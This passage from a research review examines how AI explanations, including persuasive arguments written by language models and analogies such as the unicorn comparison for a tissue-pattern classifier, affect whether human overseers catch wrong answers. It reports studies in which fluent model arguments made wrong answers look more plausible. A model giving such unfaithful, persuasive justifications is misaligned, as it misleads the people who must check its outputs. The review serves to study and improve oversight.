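RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a borderline statistically significant difference. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. The main problem was under-reliance, since people without highlights rejected correct advice about 70% of the time when their initial answer was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues infer from the nearly stable RSR that the highlights did not simply make people defer more. But each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a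 modest drop. The participants' own accuracy was also only about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of the correct answers they kept must have been lucky. The advice raised accuracy by 2.45 points with highlights and lowered it by 1.56 points without them. Neither group did significantly better than people working alone, so neither reached appropriate reliance by the researchers' own definition. Average trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups, at about 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, although their behaviour differed.

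The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that used examples with explanations that named influential features. People given examples had a higher RAIR than people given features, but a lower RSR than people given no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss in RSR could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. A designer who looked only at RAIR would have chosen the examples, and some users would have given up correct answers as a result.

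### Why explanations can help wrong answers too

Before 2020, many studies reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of spotting fake reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation they don't understand.

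Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written justification for the reasoning questions.

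On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence figure brought no significant further benefit. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a pilot with 50 participants per group, the drop was smaller when the highlights marked evidence for both possible answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this made people consider the alternative, for example by drawing attention to the complaint at the end of a review that began with praise.

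A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found much the same pattern. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. Appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow more correct advice, which does not help an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes.

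Explanations by language models may make the problem worse, because these models can argue fluently for almost any answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues support this concern with three studies of how people rated wrong answers that a model had defended.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings from other people who had seen no arguments. Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the rest. They lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44, perhaps because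 people start to doubt something obvious when somebody argues for it. Correct answers were still rated higher on average, but on the social questions their lead shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked people how convincing they found an answer before and after reading a language model's argument for it. The study used 500 common-sense questions, each with an answer only slightly worse than the correct one, and three raters for each explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose substantially with GPT-4's explanations, from 2.96 to 3.53, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. However, the groups of raters differed by up to 0.78 points in their starting ratings of the same answers, which is more than any of these increases. The models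 are also several generations old, and newer ones may well produce more convincing explanations.

In the third study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in 40 answers, each with an explanation by a language model. Ten answers were correct and thirty were wrong. Participants also said what they had based each rating on, and about 65% of the time it was the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, so the ratings were almost useless for telling which answers were correct. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

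In the study by Fan and colleagues, people who used their own knowledge trusted correct answers more than everyone else did, on average, but trusted wrong answers almost as much. This supports a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that prior knowledge can protect people from a persuasive but wrong explanation. Participants may have used their knowledge mainly on questions they found easy, so the comparison does not establish that knowledge caused the difference. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much people would have trusted the answers without one.

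In all three studies, the researchers chose the answer and told the model to argue for it, so none of them tested self-explanations in the strict sense. All three also collected ratings rather than decisions, and someone who finds a wrong answer half a point more plausible may still reject it. The studies show that a fluent argument makes a wrong answer look better, which is a reason to expect over-reliance, but they did not measure over-reliance itself. The evidence from actual decisions comes from experiments like those of Bansal and colleagues.

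### When checking costs less than trusting

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept explained answers because of a choice, often made without noticing, rather than a fixed weakness in human thinking. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort each option takes against its chance of success. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the check. On this account, many earlier experiments had little chance of finding a benefit from explanations. To check the justification for an answer to a reading question, for instance, participants had to read about as much as they would have read to answer it themselves.

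Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance more when the task is hard, because they save more work, and when they are easy to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in earlier research. As the mazes became harder, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. In two further studies, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easy to understand. In another study, with 114 participants, over-reliance decreased as the payment for correct answers increased. In the last study, with 76 participants, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanation was simple or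 the maze was hard.

Mazes suit this theory unusually well because finding a route can take minutes, but anyone who is given one can trace it with a finger and see whether it runs into a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks they do not allow this. For example, if an explanation lists the symptoms that led a model to diagnose heart disease, a doctor can check that the patient has them but cannot tell from the list whether they justify the diagnosis.

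The two sets of results differ mainly in what readers could do with the explanation. In the harder mazes, the explanation let people easily discover that an answer was wrong. Highlighted words or a paragraph of justification could have sounded just as good for a wrong answer, and testing them took about as much work as the original task. Incentives also matter, as the study with higher payments shows. A caseworker with a long queue and no time set aside for checking has a strong incentive to accept the system's answer, even if checking it would be fairly easy.

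For the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews, this suggests that a link from each statement to the matching line of the transcript would help more than a paragraph on why the summary is reliable. A caseworker could then check a date in seconds. The links would not reveal a date that the summary leaves out, because the summary would have no statement to link from.

People who look at the evidence also seem to rely on an AI system less than people who look at its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the system used its explanations slightly more often in their decisions (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These correlations do not show whether evidence makes people cautious or cautious people look for evidence. Either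 way, a record that an overseer regularly opens the explanations does not prove that she checks anything.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thought. A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that prompts people to reason for themselves, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone did.

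However, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features also made people less likely to follow correct recommendations, so an interface like this may raise RSR while lowering RAIR. That could suit a doctor who must catch a rare and dangerous error, but not an office that handles thousands of routine cases with a fairly accurate tool. The features also helped people high in "need for cognition", a disposition to seek out and enjoy mental effort, much more than others, and an organisation cannot assume that its overseers have this disposition.

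Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that language models present arguments and leave the decision to a human. A model might set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would then choose. They want the arguments to be faithful as well as useful, because an unfaithful argument is not safe to act on.

The ratings that Palta and colleagues collected give reason for caution about this proposal. When people saw an argument on each side, their ratings of correct answers fell by 0.75 points on the social questions and 0.65 on the others, while their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed (up 0.05 and down 0.17). The pilot by Bansal and colleagues was more encouraging, but it highlighted words in the review itself, which readers could check quickly. GPT-4o's arguments mostly described circumstances that might or might not hold, such as a bedroom that someone has to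 share.

### The same explanation, different readers

Technical training does not reliably protect people from reading too much into an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues showed people with and without a background in AI three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots performed the same actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed the numbers that determined its choices. Each number was the robot's learned estimate of an action's value in that situation, and the robot chose the action with the highest.

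The numbers show which action the robot preferred and by how much, but not why. Both groups overtrusted the numbers, for different reasons, and the people with an AI background did so more readily. Both groups also found uses for the explanations that the researchers had not intended. The experiment measured impressions, such as how intelligent or understandable a robot seemed, and the robots always succeeded, so it cannot show whether either group would have missed an error. But the results undermine the assumption that an organisation can make numerical explanations safe by giving them to its engineers.

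Skill at the task also changes the effect of an explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people who were good at the task adopted correct advice somewhat more often when the explanation used examples than when it showed influential features, but less skilled people did not. The difference was small and statistically weak, but it gives some reason to doubt that explanations will help the least expert readers most. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers with persuasive explanations most affected people who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI strongly.

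Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a layperson who may find a diagnosis convincing because the explanation is full of technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed or that the model has invented a finding. They recommend that researchers collect and assess ratings from experts and laypeople separately. A hospital should therefore test explanations meant for patients on patients, since doctors' approval does not show that patients could spot mistakes.

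The same caution applies to predicting a caseworker's behaviour from these experiments. Schemmer, Palta, Ajwani and their colleagues recruited participants online and paid them for short tasks about hotel reviews or common-sense questions. Fan and colleagues also recruited some of their participants online. A caseworker knows her field better and faces more serious consequences, which should make her more careful. But she also sees the same tool every day, often without learning which of its recommendations were wrong, which could make her less careful.

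## How does an analogy explain something unfamiliar?

An analogy replaces the technical terms of an explanation with something the reader already knows, so she can reason about the unfamiliar thing for herself. Her conclusions will be right only if the facts she relies on are true of both things. Psychologists have studied which facts people carry over from one to the other, and philosophers have asked when this is justified.

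### Matching relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential account of analogy called structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) starts from the comparison of a battery to a reservoir. The comparison works because both store energy and release it to power something. Their shape is irrelevant, so the fact that both are often cylindrical does not support the comparison, and a square battery would not weaken it.

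The theory describes knowledge in terms of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute concerns a single object, such as the wetness of water. A relation connects two or more objects, as when a pump pushes water. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when the pushing causes the water to flow. Someone who hears that an electric circuit is like a plumbing system then proceeds roughly as follows:

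1. She pairs each object in the source with one object in the target, such as the pipe with the wire and the pump with the battery.
2. She discards the attributes. Water is wet and transparent, but she does not expect electricity to be.
3. She keeps the relations, and assumes that what holds between the pump and the pipe also holds between the battery and the wire.
4. Where she has a choice, she prefers relations that belong to a connected system, especially a chain of causes, to isolated ones. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.
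5. She carries over whatever else belongs to that system in the source, although she has not yet observed it in the target. These additions are the candidate inferences.

If the source objects *b*₁ and *b*₂ correspond to the target objects *t*₁ and *t*₂, the analogy carries a relation *R*(*b*₁, *b*₂) over to the target as *R*(*t*₁, *t*₂), but it does not carry over an attribute *A*(*b*₁). The order of the steps can vary, because people sometimes use the relations to work out which objects correspond.

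The table follows the mapping in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983). A resistor is a component that impedes the current.

| | Plumbing (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pipe | Wire |
| | Pump | Battery |
| | Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
| Quantities | Water pressure | Voltage |
| | Narrowness | Resistance |
| | Flow rate | Current |
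| Relations | More pressure, more flow | More voltage, more current |
| | Narrower pipe, less flow | More resistance, less current |

The last two rows are a rough version of Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*, where *I* is the current, *V* the voltage and *R* the resistance. A beginner who tends to confuse voltage with current also learns that they are as different as pressure and flow.

Gentner illustrates the preference for connected systems with the comparison "heat is like water", which someone might use to explain why a warm house cools in winter. The listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid, and that water flows out of a vessel with a hole. Either fact could carry over to the house, but the listener is more likely to choose the second, which includes a cause, and to conclude that heat escapes through gaps in the walls.

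Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that later research supported these predictions. Adults mostly kept relations and omitted attributes when they interpreted analogies, and they judged an analogy sounder when the two things being compared shared a connected system of relations. People are less good at finding analogies themselves. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that early studies found people often failed to recall a useful case they knew and tended to recall cases with similar surface features instead, though other researchers later disputed this. If the finding is right, an explainer can help by supplying the familiar case, since readers often won't recall a useful one themselves.

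The rules of structure mapping depend only on the form of what people know, so they produce false candidate inferences as readily as true ones. Cutting a pipe makes water pour out, so the analogy implies that cutting a wire makes electricity pour out, but in fact the current stops. Gentner treats the plausibility of an inference as a separate matter, which people have to check against what they know of the target.

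### Two pictures of electricity

People might talk about electricity as if it were water without thinking about it that way. Gentner and Gentner tested whether the analogy affects people's reasoning. They compared the water analogy with another common one, in which current is a crowd moving through passages and a resistor is a narrow gate.

Their test problems added a second battery or a second resistor to a simple circuit. The new component was either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). If the simple circuit has a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor, its current is 6/3 = 2 amperes, and the four variations give these results:

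| Circuit | Current |
|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 12/3 = 4 amperes |
| Two batteries in parallel | 6/3 = 2 amperes |
| Two resistors in series | 6/6 = 1 ampere |
| Two resistors in parallel | 6/3 + 6/3 = 4 amperes |

Beginners tend to assume that more batteries always mean more current and more resistors always mean less, but both assumptions are wrong when the parts are connected in parallel. The water analogy should help with batteries, because stacking two reservoirs doubles the height of the water and therefore the pressure, while placing them side by side leaves both unchanged. The crowd analogy should help with resistors, because two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one. One person in an interview pictured water, treated two parallel resistors as one big pipe and wrongly predicted less current. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd, the same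 person quickly reached the right answer.

In the first experiment, 36 school and college students who knew little physics said whether the current and voltage in each circuit would be higher than, lower than or the same as in the simple one. Afterwards they reported how they had pictured electricity. The main analysis covered only two groups of these students. Seven had consistently pictured a fluid and had answered two questions about water correctly, and eight had consistently pictured moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse.

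This is weaker evidence than Gentner and Gentner suggest. They report the difference in pattern as statistically significant at the 5% level, with an *F* value of 4.53, but the usual cut-off for a comparison of this size is about 4.67. The participants also chose their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The second experiment avoided that problem by teaching students the analogies. Eighteen students read a short introduction to Ohm's law that used one of three analogies. Seven learned to think of the current as a crowd of mice, urged on by a loudspeaker that stood for the battery. The other eleven learned a water analogy, in which the battery was a pump for six students and a reservoir for five.

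Students given the mice analogy did better on parallel resistors. In that group, 93% of answers put the current at or above that of the simple circuit, compared with 58% in the pump group and 70% in the reservoir group. This scoring accepted "the same" as correct, although the current is in fact higher. On a stricter measure, where students marked the current on a scale and only a higher value counted, the figures were 71% for the mice group, 50% for the pump group and 40% for the reservoir group. With so few students, these differences were not significant.

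The reservoir analogy did not help with parallel batteries. Batteries in parallel give the same voltage as a single battery, but only 40% of the reservoir group's answers were correct, compared with 64% in the mouse group and 33% in the pump group. A likely reason is that the reservoir group did not understand combined reservoirs either. When Gentner and Gentner asked how water flows from them, the group was right only 35% of the time. In later interviews, even college-educated people described water as flowing strongly at the source and weakening along the pipe, and made the same mistake about current.

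An analogy can transfer a mistaken belief about the familiar thing as easily as a true one. A trainer who compares a summarising tool to a new clerk relies on what caseworkers believe about new clerks. If some of them think a new clerk's mistakes are mostly spelling mistakes, the comparison will lead them to look for the wrong kind of error.

### When is a candidate inference believable?

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse gave an account of analogy in science that helps to sort good inferences from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how she arranged source and target in two columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and vertical relations are the connections within each column, such as pressure causing flow. Even many horizontal similarities give little reason to expect a further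 one unless something within the source connects them to it.

Hesse's account also uses a threefold division that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy covers the features people know the source and target share, and the negative analogy covers those they know differ. The neutral analogy covers features they know the source has but have not yet established for the target. In the plumbing comparison, the effect of pressure on flow belongs to the positive analogy and the wetness of water to the negative. An electrician also places the leak from a cut pipe in the negative analogy, but for a beginner it is neutral, so the beginner may believe that a cut wire leaks electricity. Candidate inferences come from the neutral analogy, which often contains more features for the listener than the speaker realises.

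Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the source and the target must share observable similarities. Second, the vertical relations, which connect the properties within each of them, must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. Third, nothing essential to the source may belong to the negative analogy, the set of known differences between the two. For example, physicists long treated heat as a fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy failed the third requirement once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

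These requirements exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to find out whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and attraction to metal points. Nappo (2021), in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, argues that non-causal analogies form a distinct class in science, which Hesse's classification leaves out.

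In *The Analogical Mind* (1997), the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard name three constraints on analogical mapping: similarity, structure and purpose. People favour pairings that already seem alike, preserve relations and serve their goal. None of these is a strict rule, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Holyoak and Thagard were more concerned with how people find a mapping than with whether they should trust it. Purpose matters a great deal in oversight. A caseworker who wants to know when to distrust a summary needs different facts about clerks than a manager planning the office's workload does.

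An analogy can match closely in structure and still give little support to an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some people take as a sign that there could be life on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so early Mars is the better candidate for life despite being the weaker match. Judging the analogy by systematicity would count the shared cold in favour of the inference, because systematicity doesn't distinguish factors that help life from those that hinder it.

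The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore starts from the connection within the source. His test has two parts:

- **Prior association.** In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. It may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference may affect anything on which the connection depends.

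We can apply this test to the comparison between the summarising tool and the new clerk, which suggests that the tool could list its omissions. The first part of the test is satisfied, because a clerk can list her omissions if she read the whole transcript, decided what to leave out and remembers deciding. The second part requires a reason to think that the tool does something comparable and can report it. Nobody can give that reason if nobody knows how the tool's internal steps are related.

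People can use Bartha's test to decide what to examine in an analogy, but they still have to judge whether the analogy holds, because which differences matter depends on the subject. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal schema for reasoning by analogy.

### Illustration and evidence

An analogy can illustrate something the speaker already knows, or it can serve as evidence for something nobody has yet established. An electrician who explains Ohm's law by comparing voltage to water pressure is using the analogy as an illustration. Physicists established the law by measuring circuits, so if the comparison fails, the electrician can drop it and the law is unaffected.

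The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of engineers who test a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel to find out how the full-size aircraft will behave. These engineers are using an analogy as evidence. Their conclusion depends on the similarity between the model and the aircraft, so they need independent reasons to believe that air acts on both in corresponding ways.

Analogies used as evidence vary greatly in strength. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might relieve pain as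 morphine does. The analogy only gave him a reason to test this, and tests on animals and later on people confirmed it.

A listener can take an analogy as evidence when the speaker meant it as an illustration. A trainer who knows from test results that the summarising tool leaves things out can compare the tool to a clerk to make that result memorable. A caseworker who hasn't seen the results may infer from the comparison that the tool improves with experience, or that it takes more care over serious cases. The trainer's tests support neither conclusion. An explainer can prevent some of this by stating what the tests found and where the comparison stops applying.

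### The horn and the glands

*It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) proposes using analogies to make concept-level explanations understandable to laypeople. Before describing how crowd workers wrote such analogies, the paper illustrates the idea with a model that examines images of prostate tissue. The concept-level explanation attributes a diagnosis of cancer to "cribriform and fused glands", which are glands that have sieve-like holes or have merged with one another. The analogy-based version adds that this is "definitely a sign of prostate cancer" and compares it to recognising a unicorn by its horn.

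| | Unicorn (source) | Tissue sample (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A horn on the head | Cribriform and fused glands |
| What it indicates | A unicorn | Prostate cancer |
| Relation | The horn is a strong sign of a unicorn | The gland pattern is a strong sign of cancer |
| Why the sign holds | A unicorn is by definition a horned animal | The analogy supplies nothing |

He and colleagues say that the comparison lets users understand the gland pattern as a "strong pattern" that indicates the prediction, without understanding the medical concepts. It does this well because the objects correspond clearly and their attributes don't carry over. A reader who has never heard of a cribriform gland learns that the model's reason is meant to be a strong one.

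But the analogy conveys only how strong the sign is. A horn indicates a unicorn by definition, whereas pathologists have learned from experience and biology what sieve-like glands indicate. In Bartha's terms, the prior association in the source is a definition, and the same kind of connection does not hold in the target. The analogy therefore does not explain why cancer would change the glands or what else might produce a similar pattern. A reader who did carry the definition over would conclude that the sign can never be wrong.

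The unicorn analogy also doesn't explain why the model relied on the pattern, which is a separate question from why the pattern indicates cancer. The analogy fits equally well whether the model learned the association from sound examples or from images in which the pattern happened to coincide with something else, such as the stain that one hospital used.

The analogy can't even establish how strong the sign is. The original concept-level explanation mentions the glands but not how strongly they count, and "definitely" appears only in the version with the analogy. If someone has measured how often the model is right when it detects the pattern, and the figure is high, the unicorn can illustrate it. Without such a measurement, the comparison is no evidence that the figure is high, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence.

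He et al. answer the general worry about missing detail with the example of airline passengers, who decide to fly without understanding lift, drag or the engine. A patient may likewise need to know only enough to decide what to do next, and a technical account could burden her without changing her decision. This defence is reasonable where someone else is responsible for checking the diagnosis, but a person who has to decide whether to overrule the model needs to know when the sign is misleading.

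To explain something unfamiliar, the source of an analogy would have to contain a cause. Diagonal cracks in a wall, for example, can be a sign that the ground has moved, because uneven movement pulls the brickwork apart. Someone who knows this can also work out that cracks in the plaster alone may have a less serious cause, and can check whether they continue into the brick. Comparing the gland pattern a model responded to with cracks in a wall would prompt the reader to ask what else could produce the pattern and how a doctor would tell the difference. A pathologist would have to confirm that the comparison holds for the tissue, and the analogy would still not show why the model responded to the pattern.

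## How are analogies for an AI system's outputs produced?

In the unicorn example, nobody had measured how strongly the gland pattern influenced the model's output. An analogy can explain an output only if it describes a relation that holds in the system, and the main methods for producing analogies use quite different relations. Some start from a number inside the model and others from the model's behaviour on other cases, but readers can rarely tell which from the finished analogy.

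### Everyday comparisons from templates

In a study by He and colleagues, 100 crowd workers wrote 600 analogies. Half saw photographs of food labelled as high or low in calories, and the other half saw photographs of rooms labelled by type. Each photograph had one or more concepts marked, such as chocolate or a fireplace. The worker chose one of six templates to express how the concept bears on the label, then filled the blanks with a familiar pair from a different subject.

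| Kind of evidence | Template | Sample comparison |
|---|---|---|
| For the label | Definite sign of | A trunk and an elephant |
| | Typically associated with | Printers and offices, though homes have them too |
| Inconclusive | Insufficient | A chair, which could be in a living room or a bedroom |
| | Irrelevant | A stone, for recognising a continent |
| Against the label | Seldom found at | Cats and water |
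| | Contradicts | Water and electrical appliances |

Because the workers picked the template themselves, a sentence such as "chocolate is definitely a sign of high-calorie food" reflects what a worker thinks about chocolate. The sentence would be the same even if the model had ignored the chocolate and responded to the plate.

The follow-up study took the relation from a model instead. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, used a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. For each of eight medical concepts, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, the classifier computes a number *c* for how far the concept is present in the image. It multiplies each number by a learned weight *w* and bases its answer on the sum. The contribution of concept *i* is therefore

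*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

A positive contribution favours "malignant" and a negative one favours "benign". The size of the contribution determines the wording:

- |*s*ᵢ| ≥ 0.5 counts as strong evidence.
- 0.1 ≤ |*s*ᵢ| < 0.5 counts as moderate evidence.
- Below 0.1, the explanation leaves the concept out.

In the published examples, the system expresses strong evidence as "definitely a sign of" and moderate evidence as "typically associated with". It then adds a comparison drawn at random from a list for that template. The researchers selected 37 comparisons by hand, between 8 and 11 for each of the four templates that express evidence for or against a label.

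Suppose that streaks have a weight of 1.2. In an image where *c* is 0.5, their contribution is 0.6, and they are described as "definitely a sign" of malignancy. In an image where *c* is 0.4, their contribution is 0.48, and they are described as only "typically associated" with it. Both descriptions sound like general facts about skin lesions, but the wording changed because one image scored slightly lower for streaks. "Definitely" also suggests that streaks are enough to establish malignancy, but the contributions of other concepts can outweigh the 0.6.

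The method shows which answer a concept favoured in this image and whether its contribution was moderate or strong. This information is useful and comes from the step that produced the answer. It does not cover the earlier step, in which a neural network turned the photograph into the numbers *c*, so a reader cannot learn why the model detected streaks.

The randomly chosen comparison adds no information about the model and can suggest something false. For a lesion without streaks, one explanation says that streaks are a definite sign of malignancy, so their absence favours "benign", and compares this to a beak being a definite sign of a bird. Because an animal without a beak is not a bird, a reader may conclude that a lesion without streaks cannot be malignant, which the contribution does not imply. Antlers would have been safer, because they are a definite sign of a deer but most female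 deer have none.

### Helpful or merely simple?

Five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning rated about half of the 600 analogies. In 198 of the 358 usable evaluations, they judged the comparison factually correct as written, and in another 49 they judged that it would be correct if the two blanks were swapped. In the remaining 111 (31%), they judged it false either way. He et al. report the detailed ratings only for comparisons judged correct as written or with the blanks swapped.

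The correlations in the table show how closely the ranking on each quality matched the ranking on perceived helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Agreement between the experts is scored so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Quality | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the source | 4.19 | 0.312 | 0.03 |
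| Simplicity | 4.11 | 0.467 | 0.14 |
| Transferability to other contexts | 3.52 | 0.445 | 0.11 |
| Helpfulness | 3.23 | – | 0.14 |
| Relational similarity | 3.01 | 0.374 | 0.17 |
| Structural correspondence | 2.66 | 0.191 | 0.15 |

The workers' analogies scored best on being familiar and easy to read. They scored worst on relational similarity, which is how closely the relation in the source resembles the relation in the target, and on structural correspondence, which is how well the properties of the paired concepts match. Yet according to structure-mapping theory, an analogy depends on its relations.

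Structural correspondence also had the weakest link with helpfulness. Simplicity had a much stronger one, and noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the experts agreed about equally poorly on both. But the poor agreement makes every figure in the table uncertain. For example, the experts rated the helpfulness of one analogy 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2. It likened lemons, which are seldom found in high-calorie food, to hair, which is irrelevant for recognising a human.

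A designer who kept only the analogies that people call helpful would therefore tend to select simple ones, whether or not they match the target well. The skin-lesion study similarly kept only comparisons that were grammatical, factually correct and rated above 3 for simplicity, and then selected among these by hand. The room analogies in the first study also had significantly higher relational similarity than the food analogies, but the experts did not find them significantly more helpful.

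None of these ratings measures faithfulness, because the experts never examined a model. He et al. warn that an analogy built on an unfaithful concept-level explanation is also unfaithful, and may mislead people more than the explanation would because it is more persuasive.

### Four loan applicants

An analogy can also compare one pair of cases with another pair from the system's own domain. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) bases such explanations on analogical proportions, which have the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*". A program takes the case to be explained as *d* and searches the training data for three others that complete the proportion.

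The program first scales every feature to run from 0 to 1. For each feature it then computes how well the difference between *a* and *b* matches the difference between *c* and *d*:

*v*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)| if *a* − *b* and *c* − *d* have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The average over all features is the strength of the analogy. The invented credit model, which subtracts 2 for each missed payment from monthly income in thousands of euros, gives these decisions:

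| Applicant | Monthly income | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | €3,200 | 1 | Approved |
| *b* | €3,000 | 2 | Refused |
| *c* | €5,000 | 2 | Approved |
| *d* | €4,600 | 3 | Refused |

Dividing income by €10,000 gives differences of 0.02 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second, so *v* = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Dividing missed payments by 4 gives a difference of −0.25 for both pairs, so *v* = 1. The analogy has a strength of 0.99. The lender could tell *d* that she differs from *c* almost exactly as *b* differs from *a*, and that in both pairs the applicant with one more missed payment was refused.

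She learns more from these two pairs than from hearing that someone with a similar record was also refused. She might answer that her record is slightly better than that person's, whereas the pairs show how large a difference has mattered. *Some recent advances in reasoning based on analogical proportions* (2022) adds that in the first pair the same change has the same effect in another context, which suggests a possible rule.

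The rule may still be wrong. Suppose the data also contain two well-paid applicants, one earning €8,200 with one missed payment and the other earning €8,000 with two. The credit model approves both. Replacing *a* and *b* with them gives the same strength of 0.99, but the extra missed payment makes no difference, so the analogy suggests that *d* should be approved. The two analogies are equally strong but support opposite decisions because the effect of a missed payment depends on how close the applicant is to the threshold.

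Hüllermeier illustrates the method with 172 mathematics journals graded by quality, and sees an advantage in having far more possible triplets than single neighbours. For each journal, the other 171 form almost five million ordered triplets. A program is therefore likely to find a strong analogy even when no similar journal exists, but it is also more likely to find one for whatever grade the model gave. In the learning method he describes, many analogies vote on the answer, so an overseer would need to see the dissenting votes as well. Hüllermeier leaves open which analogy best explains a prediction. He describes his evidence as anecdotal and did not test the explanations on users.

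The formula also has an oddity. It would rate the analogy as weaker if *c* had earned €4,600, the same as *d*, even though the second pair would then isolate the effect of the missed payment. The income differences would be 0.02 and 0, which do not have the same sign, so *v* for income would drop to 0 and the strength of the analogy to 0.5.

In an analogical proportion, two pairs of cases differ in the same way, and their outcomes also differ in the same way. If the outcomes are past decisions by the lender's staff, the proportion describes the lender's records. It describes the model only if the program uses the model's own outputs for all four applicants. Even then, it describes the model's behaviour, not its internal steps, unless the model itself predicts by analogy.

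### Pairs that the model treats alike

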